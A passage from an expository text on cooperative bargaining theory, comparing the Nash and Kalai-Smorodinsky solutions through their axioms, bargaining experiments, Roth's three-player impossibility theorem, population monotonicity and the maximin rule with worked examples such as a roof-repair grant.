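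The example shows that independence may be reasonable for one person's choices but not for a pair's. A third dish can affect the pair's choice even if they are unlikely to pick it, because it shows how far each of them is from getting what they most want. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an unchosen agreement can have the same effect by determining a player's ideal payoff.

Nash's defenders also have an argument that does not depend on finding the independence axiom appealing. Kıbrıs describes the research programme that Nash began in 1953, in which theorists specify a game of offers or demands and work out how rational players would behave in it. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the result approaches Nash's solution as the players become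 more patient. In the dollar example, patient players would make offers close to an equal split, so the 60-cent cap would never come into play. Independence then follows from how people bargain, and we need not assume it.

The alternating-offers game supports the Nash solution only when it describes how the parties actually bargain. It does not fit cases where an arbitrator decides or where the parties begin by stating their best hopes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has strategic support, because it is the outcome of a game Moulin published in 1984.

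The two axioms are compatible on their own. The egalitarian rule satisfies both, as does a rule that always divides money equally. They conflict only when we also require Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and we can keep both by giving up scale invariance.

### What the two solutions have in common

The choice between them often makes little practical difference. Alice's gain is 16.15 under one and 17.5 under the other. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* proposes that each player must get at least the smaller of the two payoffs that the solutions would give. Alice must then gain at least 16.15 and George at least 35, which leaves only the short part of the frontier between the two solutions. Adding independence to this condition leaves only Nash's solution, and adding individual monotonicity leaves only Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Neither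 result needs symmetry or scale invariance as a separate assumption.

The same paper derives this floor from a weaker form of independence. Suppose removing some agreements moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from one point to another. A rule is at least as independent as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if its own choice then lies between these two points. Any such rule must respect the floor if it also ignores agreements that someone would veto and picks the midpoint when the feasible set is a triangle.

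Two very short characterisations underlie these results. Moulin proved in 1983 that Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies independence and always gives each player at least the average of that player's best and worst payoffs, which is what a random dictator would provide. The proof is the triangle argument above, with the random-dictator condition fixing the midpoint. Anbarci's 1998 counterpart for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses monotonicity and a condition called the balanced focal point. This condition requires the rule to choose the outer corner (a, b) of any figure with corners d, (a, b), (λa, 0) and (0, λb), measured in gains, where λ is between 1 and 2. The areas on either side of that corner are equal, so we can regard the two players' concessions there as equivalent.

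Alice and George's smaller set T is a figure of this kind, with (a, b) = (16.15, 37.69) and λ = 13/7. Anbarci's condition therefore selects K in T directly, and monotonicity extends the choice to S. The condition replaces the rescaling, symmetry and Pareto optimality used in the 1975 proof.

Both solutions also belong to a family of rules that Sobel introduced in 2001 and *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes. Each rule raises the two relative gains to a power p, averages them, takes the p-th root, and chooses the outcome that makes the result largest. The number p is at most 1 and determines how much the rule favours the player who is behind.

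| Value of p | Rule | Alice's gain | George's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relative utilitarianism | 20 | 30 |
| approaching 0 | Nash | 17.5 | 35 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean of relative gains | 16.83 | 36.35 |
| approaching −∞ | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 16.15 | 37.69 |

Nash's solution always lies between relative utilitarianism and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a result that Rachmilevitch credits to Cao (1982). The choice between Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore looks more like a question of how much extra weight to give the player with the smaller relative gain than a disagreement over principles. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives weight only to that player.

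Rachmilevitch also connects the solutions with the egalitarian and equal-loss rules, which compare utilities between people. Among scale-invariant rules for two players, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution always gives each player at least the smaller of that player's payoffs under these two rules. If we rescale utilities so that both players have the same ideal gain, the two rules pick the same point, which is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement. Any rule that guarantees this minimum must therefore pick that point, and scale invariance extends the result to every other scale. Someone who is torn between equal gains and equal losses, and who doubts that the players' utility units are comparable, has good reason to choose this solution.

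### Other routes to the solution

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies a weaker version of independence that applies only to cuts that leave the ideal point unchanged. The segment from d to the ideal point then stays the same, and so does the last feasible point on it. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, describes this weak independence as common ground between the two solutions, and notes that it replaces monotonicity in proofs for sets that are not convex.

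On convex sets, Nash's solution also satisfies weak independence, so this axiom cannot distinguish it from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) therefore combines a restricted form of independence with a condition on how the agreement changes when a player's disagreement payoff rises. For example, in the problem with corners (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0), raising player 2's disagreement payoff from 0 to 0.1 leaves Nash's solution at (0.75, 0.75) but moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from there to about (0.71, 0.76), which benefits player 2.

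Pareto optimality is the easiest of Nash's axioms to do without. Roth showed in 1977 that we can replace it with the requirement that everyone end up strictly better off than at d. To see why, suppose d is zero and a rule picks an agreement x that is worse than some other agreement y. If we shrink each player's scale by the factor that turns y into x, the shrunken set lies inside the original one and contains x, so independence requires the rule to choose x again. But scale invariance requires it to choose the shrunken version of x, which is a different point.

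The same substitution does not work with the 1975 axioms. A rule that gives each player half of their Kalai-Smorodinsky gain is symmetric, scale invariant and monotonic, and leaves everyone better off than d, but it is not Pareto optimal. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) obtains results analogous to Roth's, but any such result needs a further condition.

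Peitler argues against both solutions. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people who want it equally. Under both solutions, the arbitrator should toss a coin. But by the expected utility property, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, so an arbitrator cannot strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. Peitler calls a bargaining rule rational if it could express the preferences of an arbitrator with this property, and shows that Pareto optimality, scale invariance, weak independence and a mild form of symmetry, together with two conditions on randomising, lead to relative utilitarianism. Under that rule, Alice and George would carry out plan Q without a lottery.

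Many people will feel that a coin toss is fairer than handing the object to one person. Peitler attributes this feeling to considerations outside the model. The loser may mind less after a public coin toss, the toss may only be breaking a tie, or it may guard against a biased arbitrator. A rational arbitrator can take all of these into account. But someone who believes that people can be owed an equal chance for its own sake will think the list is incomplete, and will see no reason for an arbitrator's judgment to follow the same rules as one person's preferences.

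### Do people bargain this way?

If the axioms describe how players behave, experimenters can test them. Nydegger and Owen put 60 male undergraduates in pairs, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. They gave each student a dollar for turning up, then let each pair talk freely about how to divide some more money. If a pair failed to agree, neither player got more than the dollar.

| What the pair divided | Nash predicts | Kalai-Smorodinsky predicts | What all ten pairs did |
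|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 50¢ and 50¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ |
| One dollar, with player 1 limited to 60¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ | 37.5¢ and 62.5¢ | 50¢ and 50¢ |
| 60 poker chips, worth 2¢ each to player 1 and 1¢ each to player 2 | 60¢ and 30¢ | 60¢ and 30¢ | 40¢ and 40¢ |

Every pair divided the money equally. Nydegger and Owen took the result for the capped dollar as support for independence over monotonicity. It counts against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but not against monotonicity itself. When the cap is removed, player 1 still gets 50 cents, and monotonicity requires only that player 1 not lose. The prediction of 37.5 cents follows from monotonicity only in combination with scale invariance, which failed with the poker chips, where the pairs equalised the money by giving 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less.

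These students bargained as the egalitarian solution predicts, and that solution satisfies both disputed axioms. The study used ten pairs per condition and small sums of money, so we cannot infer from it how people bargain when an equal split is expensive or hard to identify.

Navarro and Veszteg tested the axioms on a larger scale, with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. In each round, two anonymous participants had five minutes to divide 150 hens between their virtual chicken farms. They could chat and make as many proposals as they liked. Each egg earned one euro cent or one yen. The 12 treatments differed in how many eggs each farmer's hens laid, how many hens each farmer would get without an agreement, and whether one farmer paid a 66% tax on earnings above some limit. Participants could see both farms' details and simulate both farms' profits.

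About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all 150 hens, which supports Pareto optimality for pairs that settle. When the farms were identical, 94 of the 105 pairs divided the hens equally. Scale invariance again predicted poorly. When one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, it predicted that the farmers would still take 75 hens each, but most pairs gave 50 hens to the farmer with the better layers and 100 to the other, so that both got 100 eggs.

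The taxes tested independence and monotonicity. In one treatment, the farms were alike except that one farmer paid tax on earnings above 75. An equal division kept that farmer's earnings just within the limit, so independence predicted no change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the taxed farmer about 66 hens and the other 84, because the tax lowers the most that the taxed farmer could earn. The overwhelming majority of agreements were equal divisions, as they had been without the tax. In two other treatments, the limit was too low for the usual agreement. The taxed farmers earned about 11 units less and their partners about 10 more, in the direction monotonicity predicts, although one of the two comparisons was not significant in Paris.

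Both theories take for granted that nobody accepts less than their fallback, the payoff they would get by walking away, but the most surprising finding is that people sometimes do. In one treatment, a farmer could earn 180 by refusing to agree, while an equal division of earnings gave both sides 100. Equal division was still the most common agreement, and 52% of all agreements in that treatment left someone below their fallback. Equal divisions became rare only when they would have required the stronger party to give up 62% or more of the fallback payoff. Navarro and Veszteg found that the rule closest to the data on average was "deal-me-out", which divides earnings equally unless that leaves someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both fit the data poorly.

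A defender of scale invariance can object that these experiments measured money, while the axiom is about utility. If participants dislike inequality, their utilities depend on both players' earnings, so the true feasible set differs from the one the experimenters used. The objection is fair, but it makes the axiom very hard to test and gives little help to an arbitrator who has to work with sums of money that both sides can see.

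Another possibility is that people ignore advantages they received by chance. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs, but players still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. In about a quarter of cases, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than disagreement.

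Newer evidence is less favourable to independence than the 1974 study was. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) found that pairs avoided equal earnings when another agreement was better for both, and that many pairs gave up an equal and Pareto optimal agreement for an unequal one with a larger total. They also found a compromise effect that violates independence, much like the diners' switch to roast beef when shrimp appears on the menu. *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes*, an experiment with bargainers of unequal status, also reports that removing feasible agreements affects what people settle on. These findings suggest that Luce and Raiffa were right to suspect that agreements nobody chooses can affect the outcome, though they do not show that people equalise relative gains.

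## Why equal relative gains fail with three or more players

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same definition for any number of players. It picks the last feasible point on the segment from the disagreement point d to the ideal point a. Nash's solution also extends, by maximizing the product of n gains instead of two, and it still satisfies all its axioms. Roth showed in 1979 that with three or more players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not satisfy all of its axioms, and that no other rule does either.

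### A set that the segment leaves at once

Roth's example gives only payoffs, which the following story illustrates. A grant will pay a builder to repair one of two neighbours' roofs. All three must agree on which roof, or the grant lapses and everyone gets 0. A neighbour gains 1 if the builder repairs their roof and 0 otherwise, and the builder earns a fee worth 1 either way. In the order neighbour 1, neighbour 2, builder, the payoffs from the two plans are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The feasible set contains these two points, the disagreement point (0, 0, 0), and all lotteries over these three points.

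Each person gets 1 under some plan, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1). A lottery that picks roof 1 with probability p and roof 2 with probability q gives payoffs (p, q, p + q). The builder always gains as much as the two neighbours together, so the three gains can be equal only if they are all zero. The equal-ratio rule therefore selects the disagreement point. The maximin rule selects a coin toss between the roofs, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) and is better for all three.

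The feasible set is a triangle in three-dimensional space, and the segment towards (1, 1, 1) touches it only at the corner (0, 0, 0). This cannot happen with two players. In a plane, their favourite agreements lie on either side of the segment from d to a, so the line joining them must cross it, and the crossing point is feasible. In three dimensions, the segment can miss every feasible point other than d.

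Free disposal fixes this failure if the players can also use lotteries. Free disposal is a mild assumption here, since the builder can always decline part of the fee. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes an extreme case without lotteries, in which one player can gain only if the others gain nothing, and the rule leaves everybody at the default. If the players can randomise, they can draw lots for who gets their favourite agreement, which gives each of n players a relative gain of at least 1/n. With free disposal they can reduce every gain to exactly 1/n, so the equal-ratio rule never gives less than that.

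### The half of the fee that nobody gets

With free disposal, the feasible set consists of all payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the neighbours' gains add up to at most 1. The segment now stays feasible up to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The coin toss between the roofs still gives (1/2, 1/2, 1), so the builder loses half the fee at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) without making either neighbour better off.

*Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) reaches the same point without free disposal by adding outcomes that benefit only one player. In the story, the builder repairing roof 1 for free would be such an outcome. A coin toss between that and a paid repair of roof 2 gives everyone 1/2. The three people would be agreeing that the builder should sometimes work unpaid, only to keep the gains equal.

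This failure is milder than the first, in which the rule stopped while all three people could still gain. Here, by the free-disposal argument used for Alice and George, no agreement gives everyone more than the chosen point K, so the rule is weakly Pareto optimal for any number of players.

With two players, full Pareto optimality followed because an agreement that helped Alice without hurting George could be mixed with a little of George's favourite, so that both gained. The builder's extra half cannot be shared out in this way, because mixing in some of either neighbour's favourite plan makes the other neighbour worse off. The neighbours are in conflict only with each other, so the builder cannot ease that conflict by giving something up.

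The same waste can occur without the odd structure of the previous example, where the builder's favourite plans also suit somebody else. In another example from Goel and Krishnaswamy, any of three players can take everything, as when people divide a cake, and they can also agree on (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). The equal-ratio rule picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) gives the third player more and the others no less.

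The waste disappears, at least formally, if the builder can pass some of the fee to the neighbours. Suppose each unit the builder gives up raises the neighbours' combined gain by c, and nobody can gain more than 1 in total. With equal relative gains, each player then gains (1 + c)/(2 + c).

| Value of c | Everyone's gain | What the builder gives up | What the neighbours gain from it, together |
|---|---|---|---|
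| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

For every c above zero, the agreement is Pareto optimal, because the builder could not get more without a neighbour getting less. But at c = 0.01 the builder gives up almost half the fee so that each neighbour can gain a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who objects to the result at c = 0 will probably object to this one too, even though it is Pareto optimal.

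### Roth's impossibility theorem

Roth proved that with three or more players, no rule is Pareto optimal, symmetric and restrictedly monotone. Restricted monotonicity requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. So no rule can keep the symmetry and restricted monotonicity of the equal-ratio rule and avoid its waste.

The proof compares two sets, one of which is the set of roof plans. On that set, a Pareto optimal rule must choose a lottery between the two repairs, with no chance of the grant lapsing, and every such lottery gives the builder 1.

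The other set adds a third plan, in which the builder repairs one roof and gives the whole fee to the neighbour whose roof isn't repaired, for payoffs of (1, 1, 0). With free disposal, the feasible set is every combination of payoffs between 0 and 1 that adds up to at most 2, which is the case c = 1 in the table. The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1). The set is symmetric, because in each of the three plans two people get 1 and the third gets nothing. Symmetry and Pareto optimality therefore require (2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

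The larger set contains the smaller one and has the same ideal point, so by restricted monotonicity the builder's payoff must not fall. But it falls from 1 to 2/3, so no rule can meet all three conditions.

For n players, Roth's larger set has payoffs between 0 and 1 that sum to at most n − 1, and the symmetric choice gives everyone (n − 1)/n. In the smaller set, players 1 and 2 compete and everyone else gets 1. The contradiction remains for every n ≥ 3, although with this pair of sets, each of the other players loses only 1/n when the set expands.

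The argument does not use scale invariance, so dropping that axiom does not remove the contradiction, even for rules that freely compare one person's utility with another's. With two players, however, dropping it allows the egalitarian rule, which satisfies both monotonicity and independence.

García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2015) proved in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that Pareto optimality and restricted monotonicity conflict for three or more players even without symmetry. Roth's sets show why. In the original roof problem, every Pareto optimal agreement gives the builder a payoff of 1. If only the repair of roof 2 and the unpaid repair are available, every Pareto optimal agreement gives neighbour 2 a payoff of 1. If only the repair of roof 1 and the unpaid repair are available, every one gives neighbour 1 a payoff of 1. All three problems have the ideal point (1,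 1, 1) and lie inside the larger set. A rule that satisfies both conditions must therefore give each person at least 1 in the larger set, which is impossible because the payoffs there add up to at most 2.

By the stronger theorem, giving the players unequal power does not solve the problem. Suppose neighbour 1 chooses first, neighbour 2 chooses among the outcomes tied for neighbour 1's favourite, and the builder chooses last. With two players, a rule of this kind fails only symmetry. In the three-player roof problem, it selects roof 1, and the builder earns the fee. Once the third plan is available, it selects (1, 1, 0), and the builder's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

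### Where the two-player proof breaks

Kalai and Smorodinsky's uniqueness proof started from a small symmetric set, found the choice there, and then enlarged the set while keeping the ideal point fixed. Most of this still works with three players. The small set now consists of all mixtures of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and everything below them. It is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must choose (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). It also lies inside the roof problem with free disposal, so monotonicity guarantees every player at least 1/2 in that problem too.

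The two-player proof ended here because K, the small set's solution, was Pareto optimal in the larger set and no other agreement gave both players as much. In the roof problem K is only weakly Pareto optimal, and (1/2, 1/2, 1) also gives everyone at least 1/2. A Pareto optimal rule has to choose that point instead, and the contradiction appears only when the set grows again.

| Feasible set, from smallest to largest | What the three conditions require | Equal-ratio rule |
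|---|---|---|
| Small symmetric set | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| The two roof plans, with free disposal | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| All three plans, with free disposal | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

The builder's payoff under the three conditions rises from 1/2 to 1 and then falls to 2/3. The equal-ratio rule avoids this fall because it never gives the builder a payoff of 1.

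The builder may not have been wronged. Every agreement that is in the largest set but not in the middle one gives the builder less than 1 and the neighbours a larger total than they could have had before. Before the third plan came up, the builder earned the full fee because nobody else had any use for it. Now the fee can compensate the neighbour whose roof still leaks. Under restricted monotonicity, the builder is entitled to keep the 1 when new opportunities arise, which is much harder to accept with three players than with two. In 1983, Imai weakened monotonicity to make it compatible with Pareto optimality and arrived at the leximin rule.

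### What the equal-ratio rule keeps

Giving up Pareto optimality makes it possible to keep nearly all the other properties. Roth notes that the equal-ratio rule remains symmetric, scale invariant and restrictedly monotone for any number of players, and that it is weakly Pareto optimal if players can dispose of utility. Restricted monotonicity follows almost immediately, because fixing d and a also fixes the segment between them, and the last feasible point on that segment cannot move closer to d as the feasible set grows.

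With free disposal, the rule also satisfies individual monotonicity, the stronger axiom from 1975. Suppose the set grows and only player 1's ideal payoff rises. The old agreement is still feasible, and from there the other players can throw away payoff until their relative gains, measured against the new ideal point, equal player 1's. Player 1's payoff is unchanged, and the rule chooses either this point or a better one on the segment from the disagreement point to the new ideal point.

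The uniqueness proof can also be repaired without full Pareto optimality. In *Stagnation proofness in n-agent bargaining problems* (2017), García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar use a condition called restricted strong monotonicity, which requires that when the feasible set grows and the ideal point does not change, either every player gains or no payoff changes. In the step from the small symmetric set to the roof problem, the players cannot all gain because the neighbours' payoffs already add up to 1, so the choice must stay at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The same reasoning works for every feasible set with free disposal, so the equal-ratio rule is the only one that satisfies restricted strong monotonicity, symmetry, scale invariance and weak Pareto optimality.

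Without symmetry, the same paper obtains a family of rules. Each follows a fixed curve from the disagreement point to the ideal point, along which every player's payoff rises, and selects the last feasible point. Only the straight segment treats the players alike. The result also requires that, unless the ideal point is already feasible, some enlargement of the feasible set with the same ideal point makes at least one player better off.

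García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar describe restricted strong monotonicity as full solidarity, since the players benefit from new opportunities together or not at all. In the roof problem, the axiom denies the builder half a fee because the neighbours cannot share in it. Readers who found that result absurd have no reason to accept the axiom, so the theorem will not persuade them.

### When newcomers share the same resources

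William Thomson found a different justification, which only makes sense when the number of players can vary. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) considers what should happen when more people arrive and the resources stay the same. Its key condition, population monotonicity, is that no incumbent may gain when newcomers arrive. Formally, the incumbents' own problem is the slice of the larger problem in which the newcomers get nothing, and each incumbent must receive at least as much in the slice as in the larger problem. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) motivates this as solidarity, on the grounds that the newcomers' claims are as legitimate as anyone's and everybody should share in meeting them.

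For example, when two players divide a dollar and player 1 can receive at most 60 cents, equal relative gains give them 37.5 and 62.5 cents. If a third player with no cap joins, the ideal payoffs become 60, 100 and 100 cents, and the division becomes 23.1, 38.5 and 38.5 cents. The first two players each keep about 62% of their earlier shares.

The equal-ratio rule always behaves this way. Any payoffs the incumbents can get in the larger problem are also available to them when the newcomers receive nothing, so their ideal payoffs are the same in both problems. If everyone can have a relative gain of r in the larger problem, the incumbents can all have at least r on their own.

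Thomson proved that this is the only rule that satisfies population monotonicity, weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance, continuity and anonymity. Continuity means that a small change in the feasible set changes the agreement only slightly. Anonymity means that relabelling the players only relabels their payoffs. The 1983 summary lists Pareto optimality, but this has to mean the weak form, since the rule does not always satisfy the full form. The 1989 book lists symmetry instead of anonymity.

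A condition about newcomers can determine what two incumbents get. Suppose the incumbents' problem is rescaled so that the ideal point is (1, 1), and let K = (r, r) be the point with equal relative gains. Now suppose a third player joins. Players 2 and 3 face a copy of the original problem, and so do players 3 and 1, with the first-named player in the place of 1 and the second in the place of 2. The three-player problem consists of these three two-player problems, the point (r, r, r), all mixtures of them, and everything below. If each player moves into the next one's position, this problem stays the same, so by anonymity all three must get the same payoff. Weak Pareto optimality makes that payoff r, because no larger equal payoff is feasible even for the two incumbents alone. Population monotonicity then gives each incumbent at least r in the original problem, and with two players only K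 does that.

With more incumbents, the construction needs more newcomers, and K may be only weakly Pareto optimal, in which case the argument relies on continuity. As the share of the fee that the builder can usefully pass on falls towards zero, everyone's gain falls towards 1/2. If a rule paid the builder in full when that share is exactly zero, the builder's gain would jump from about 1/2 to 1, which would violate continuity. The five axioms together therefore require the waste.

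*Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) shows that replacing scale invariance with independence of irrelevant alternatives in the 1989 list gives the egalitarian rule. Solidarity with newcomers thus supports equal gains as well as equal relative gains, and the choice between them again depends on whether the players' utilities are comparable.

Population monotonicity is also considered desirable outside bargaining theory. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) studies how to divide a cake into one connected piece per person. One of the two rules it recommends gives everyone the largest possible equal share of the cake, as each person values it. This rule is weakly Pareto optimal and population monotonic, and it guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of the cake's value to them.

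Nash's solution can violate the condition. Suppose one flatmate wants music in the shared kitchen and another wants quiet, and each one's payoff is the fraction of the time they get their way. Nash's solution and the equal-ratio rule both divide the time equally. Then a third flatmate who also wants music moves in. The product of the three gains is largest when there is music two thirds of the time, so under Nash's solution the first music lover gains from the newcomer's arrival. The equal-ratio rule still divides the time equally. It would do so even if nine people wanted music and one wanted quiet, whereas Nash's solution would then allow music 90% of the time.

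I doubt many people would count this against Nash's solution. Solidarity is a reason to share a burden, and the newcomer is no burden to the first music lover. The condition is more convincing when people divide goods that only one of them can consume. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* reports that Nash's solution meets the condition when there is a single such good to divide, but not always when there are two or more.

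## The maximin rule, its ties and its dominated outcomes

Under the equal-ratio rule, the builder loses half the fee because all players must have the same relative gain. The maximin rule makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible but allows other players to have more, so the builder in the roof problem can keep the whole fee.

Write ρ_i for player i's relative gain. The maximin value is

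r* = max over all u in S of min(ρ_1, ρ_2, …, ρ_n)

and the maximin rule picks every agreement whose smallest relative gain is r*. There may be more than one.

The formula does not need to exclude agreements that leave someone below d, because the smallest relative gain in such an agreement is negative, while at d it is zero. Some agreement makes everyone better off than d, so r* is above zero, and it cannot exceed 1.

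A maximum exists because the smallest relative gain changes continuously with u, as each relative gain does, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set such as S. If Alice and George could come as close as they liked to the line between plans Q and R without reaching it, they could always raise the smaller relative gain a little further, and no agreement would be best. This argument does not use convexity, but when S is convex, the maximin agreements also form a convex set, because a lottery between two agreements that both guarantee r* also guarantees r*.

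### Computing it by linear programming

Suppose the players can mix m plans in any proportions. Let p_k be the probability of plan k, G_ik player i's gain from it, and A_i player i's ideal gain. The maximin value is the solution of this problem:

- Choose p_1, …, p_m and r to make r as large as possible.
- For every player i, p_1 G_i1 + … + p_m G_im must be at least r A_i.
- The probabilities must add up to 1, and none may be negative.

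The objective and constraints involve only sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve even with many thousands of unknowns. Finding the ideal gains takes one smaller program per player, which maximises that player's expected gain while keeping everyone else's at zero or above.

For Alice and George, with shares x, y and z for plans P, Q and R, the two constraints are

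30x + 20y ≥ 30r and 30y + 70z ≥ 70r

and the solution is the mixture of Q and R found earlier, with r = 7/13. These payoffs come from an example by Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, where two companies share a shop and divide the year among three ways of setting it up.

If we replace each "at least" with "equals", the program computes the equal-ratio rule instead. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* formulates that rule equivalently, as the longest feasible step from d towards the ideal point.

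No agreement can raise the smaller of the two relative gains above 7/13. To confirm this, score each outcome by a weighted average of the relative gains, with weight 6/13 for Alice and 7/13 for George. Plan P scores 6/13, Q and R both score 7/13, and disagreement scores 0. A lottery's score is an average of these scores, so it is at most 7/13. The smaller relative gain is never more than the weighted average, so it is also at most 7/13.

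Such weights always exist. By the duality theorem of linear programming, or by von Neumann's minimax theorem when S has a curved boundary,

r* = min over all weights w of max over all u in S of (w_1 ρ_1 + … + w_n ρ_n)

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Solvers report these weights along with the answer, and they carry useful information. A player with a positive weight gets exactly r* in every maximin agreement, because a larger gain for that player would push the weighted average above r*. In the roof problem the weights are 1/2 for each neighbour and 0 for the builder. The neighbours are the ones who limit r*, and the program places no value on what the builder gets beyond it.

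### Two rules under one name

Both rules are called the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, sometimes in the same article. Kıbrıs defines the solution by the maximin formula for any number of players, then describes it as the point where the segment from d to the ideal point meets the boundary of S. Goel and Krishnaswamy use the name for the equal-ratio rule, which they criticise for not being Pareto optimal, but also describe the solution as equivalent to maximising the smallest utility among the players. In *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), Han, Banerjee and Sun use the rule to choose one prediction model for several groups of people. They present the maximin formula as the generalisation to more than two players, and warn that it may then have several solutions or dominated ones.

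Han and colleagues credit the formula to Moulin's *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984), which presents a game that leads players to the solution. Goel and Krishnaswamy, who follow its model closely, say that it assumes each player's favourite agreement leaves everyone else with their disagreement payoff, as when people divide a cake and each wants all of it. In the later textbook chapter, Moulin defines the solution for n players as the unique agreement that is Pareto optimal and gives everyone the same relative gain. This definition doesn't cover problems that have no such agreement. The roof problem has none, with or without free disposal, because Pareto optimality gives the builder 1 and the neighbours cannot both have 1.

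The two rules are easy to confuse because, under free disposal, they have the same value. In a maximin agreement everyone has a relative gain of at least r*. If the players throw away whatever they have above that, they reach a point K where all relative gains equal r*. K is on the segment from d to the ideal point, and no later point on the segment is feasible, since it would give everyone more than r*. So K is the equal-ratio agreement.

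K is also a maximin agreement. The others are exactly those that give everybody at least as much as K does, so the equal-ratio rule picks the worst maximin agreement.

The maximin and equal-ratio rules are equivalent on convex feasible sets with two players, but not with three. The roof problem with free disposal is convex, and there the equal-ratio rule picks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) while the maximin rule also allows (1/2, 1/2, 1). Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, carefully separates the two, calling the first the relative maximin rule and the second the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and explains that they differ only in how they treat ties. But Nakamura also describes them as equivalent when the feasible set is convex, which the roof problem contradicts.

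Without free disposal, even the smallest gain under the maximin rule can differ from the gain each player gets when gains are equalised. Suppose each of three players can take everything, or they can agree on (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). The maximin rule picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). To equalise the gains, the players would have to lower player 3's gain by giving some probability to the outcomes where player 1 or player 2 takes everything. With a probability of 1/12 on each, everyone gets 7/12, or about 0.583, which is worse for all three players than (0.6, 0.6, 0.7).

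| Problem | Equal-ratio rule | Maximin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two roof plans, no free disposal | (0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 1) |
| Two roof plans, free disposal | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, x) for any x from 1/2 to 1 |
| Anyone can take everything, or all agree on (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), no free disposal | (0.583, 0.583, 0.583) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) |
| The same, with (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) also available | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6, x) for any x from 0.6 to 0.7 |

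### How much the rule guarantees

The maximin rule gives each of n players at least 1/n of their ideal gain, because drawing lots to decide whose favourite agreement to adopt would already give every player an expected gain of at least that much.

Moulin's chapter states the same guarantee for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions and proves it for two players. Unlike the equal-ratio rule, the maximin rule provides this guarantee even without free disposal.

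When n people divide a dollar, r* is exactly 1/n, but in other problems it is often much higher. In an exercise from Moulin's chapter, five colleagues share an office and choose from six music programmes.

| Colleague | Programmes this colleague likes |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, E, F |
| 4 | C, D, F |
| 5 | D, E, F |

Each colleague likes three of the six programmes. If all six get equal time, everyone hears music they like half the time. No schedule does better for the least satisfied colleague, because every programme pleases exactly one of colleagues 1 and 5. So r* is 1/2, although the guarantee for five players is only 1/5. Other schedules, such as A for half the time and F for the other half, produce the same payoffs, so the rule determines each person's payoff but, in this case, not the schedule.

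Another of Moulin's examples has one repairer and three broken computers. Ann's needs one hour of work, Bob's four and Charles's five, and each owner waits until their own is ready. The longest anyone can wait is ten hours, and we measure gains from that wait. If the repairer takes the computers in random order, then in any pair, each owner is equally likely to come first. Ann therefore expects to wait for her own hour plus half of the other nine, or 5.5 hours, while Bob expects 7 hours and Charles 7.5. Each expected wait is halfway between the owner's longest and shortest possible waits.

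Nothing improves on this for all three. Moulin points out that Ann's wait, plus four times Bob's, plus five times Charles's, comes to 71 in every order. In terms of relative gains, this means that

9ρ_Ann + 24ρ_Bob + 25ρ_Charles = 29

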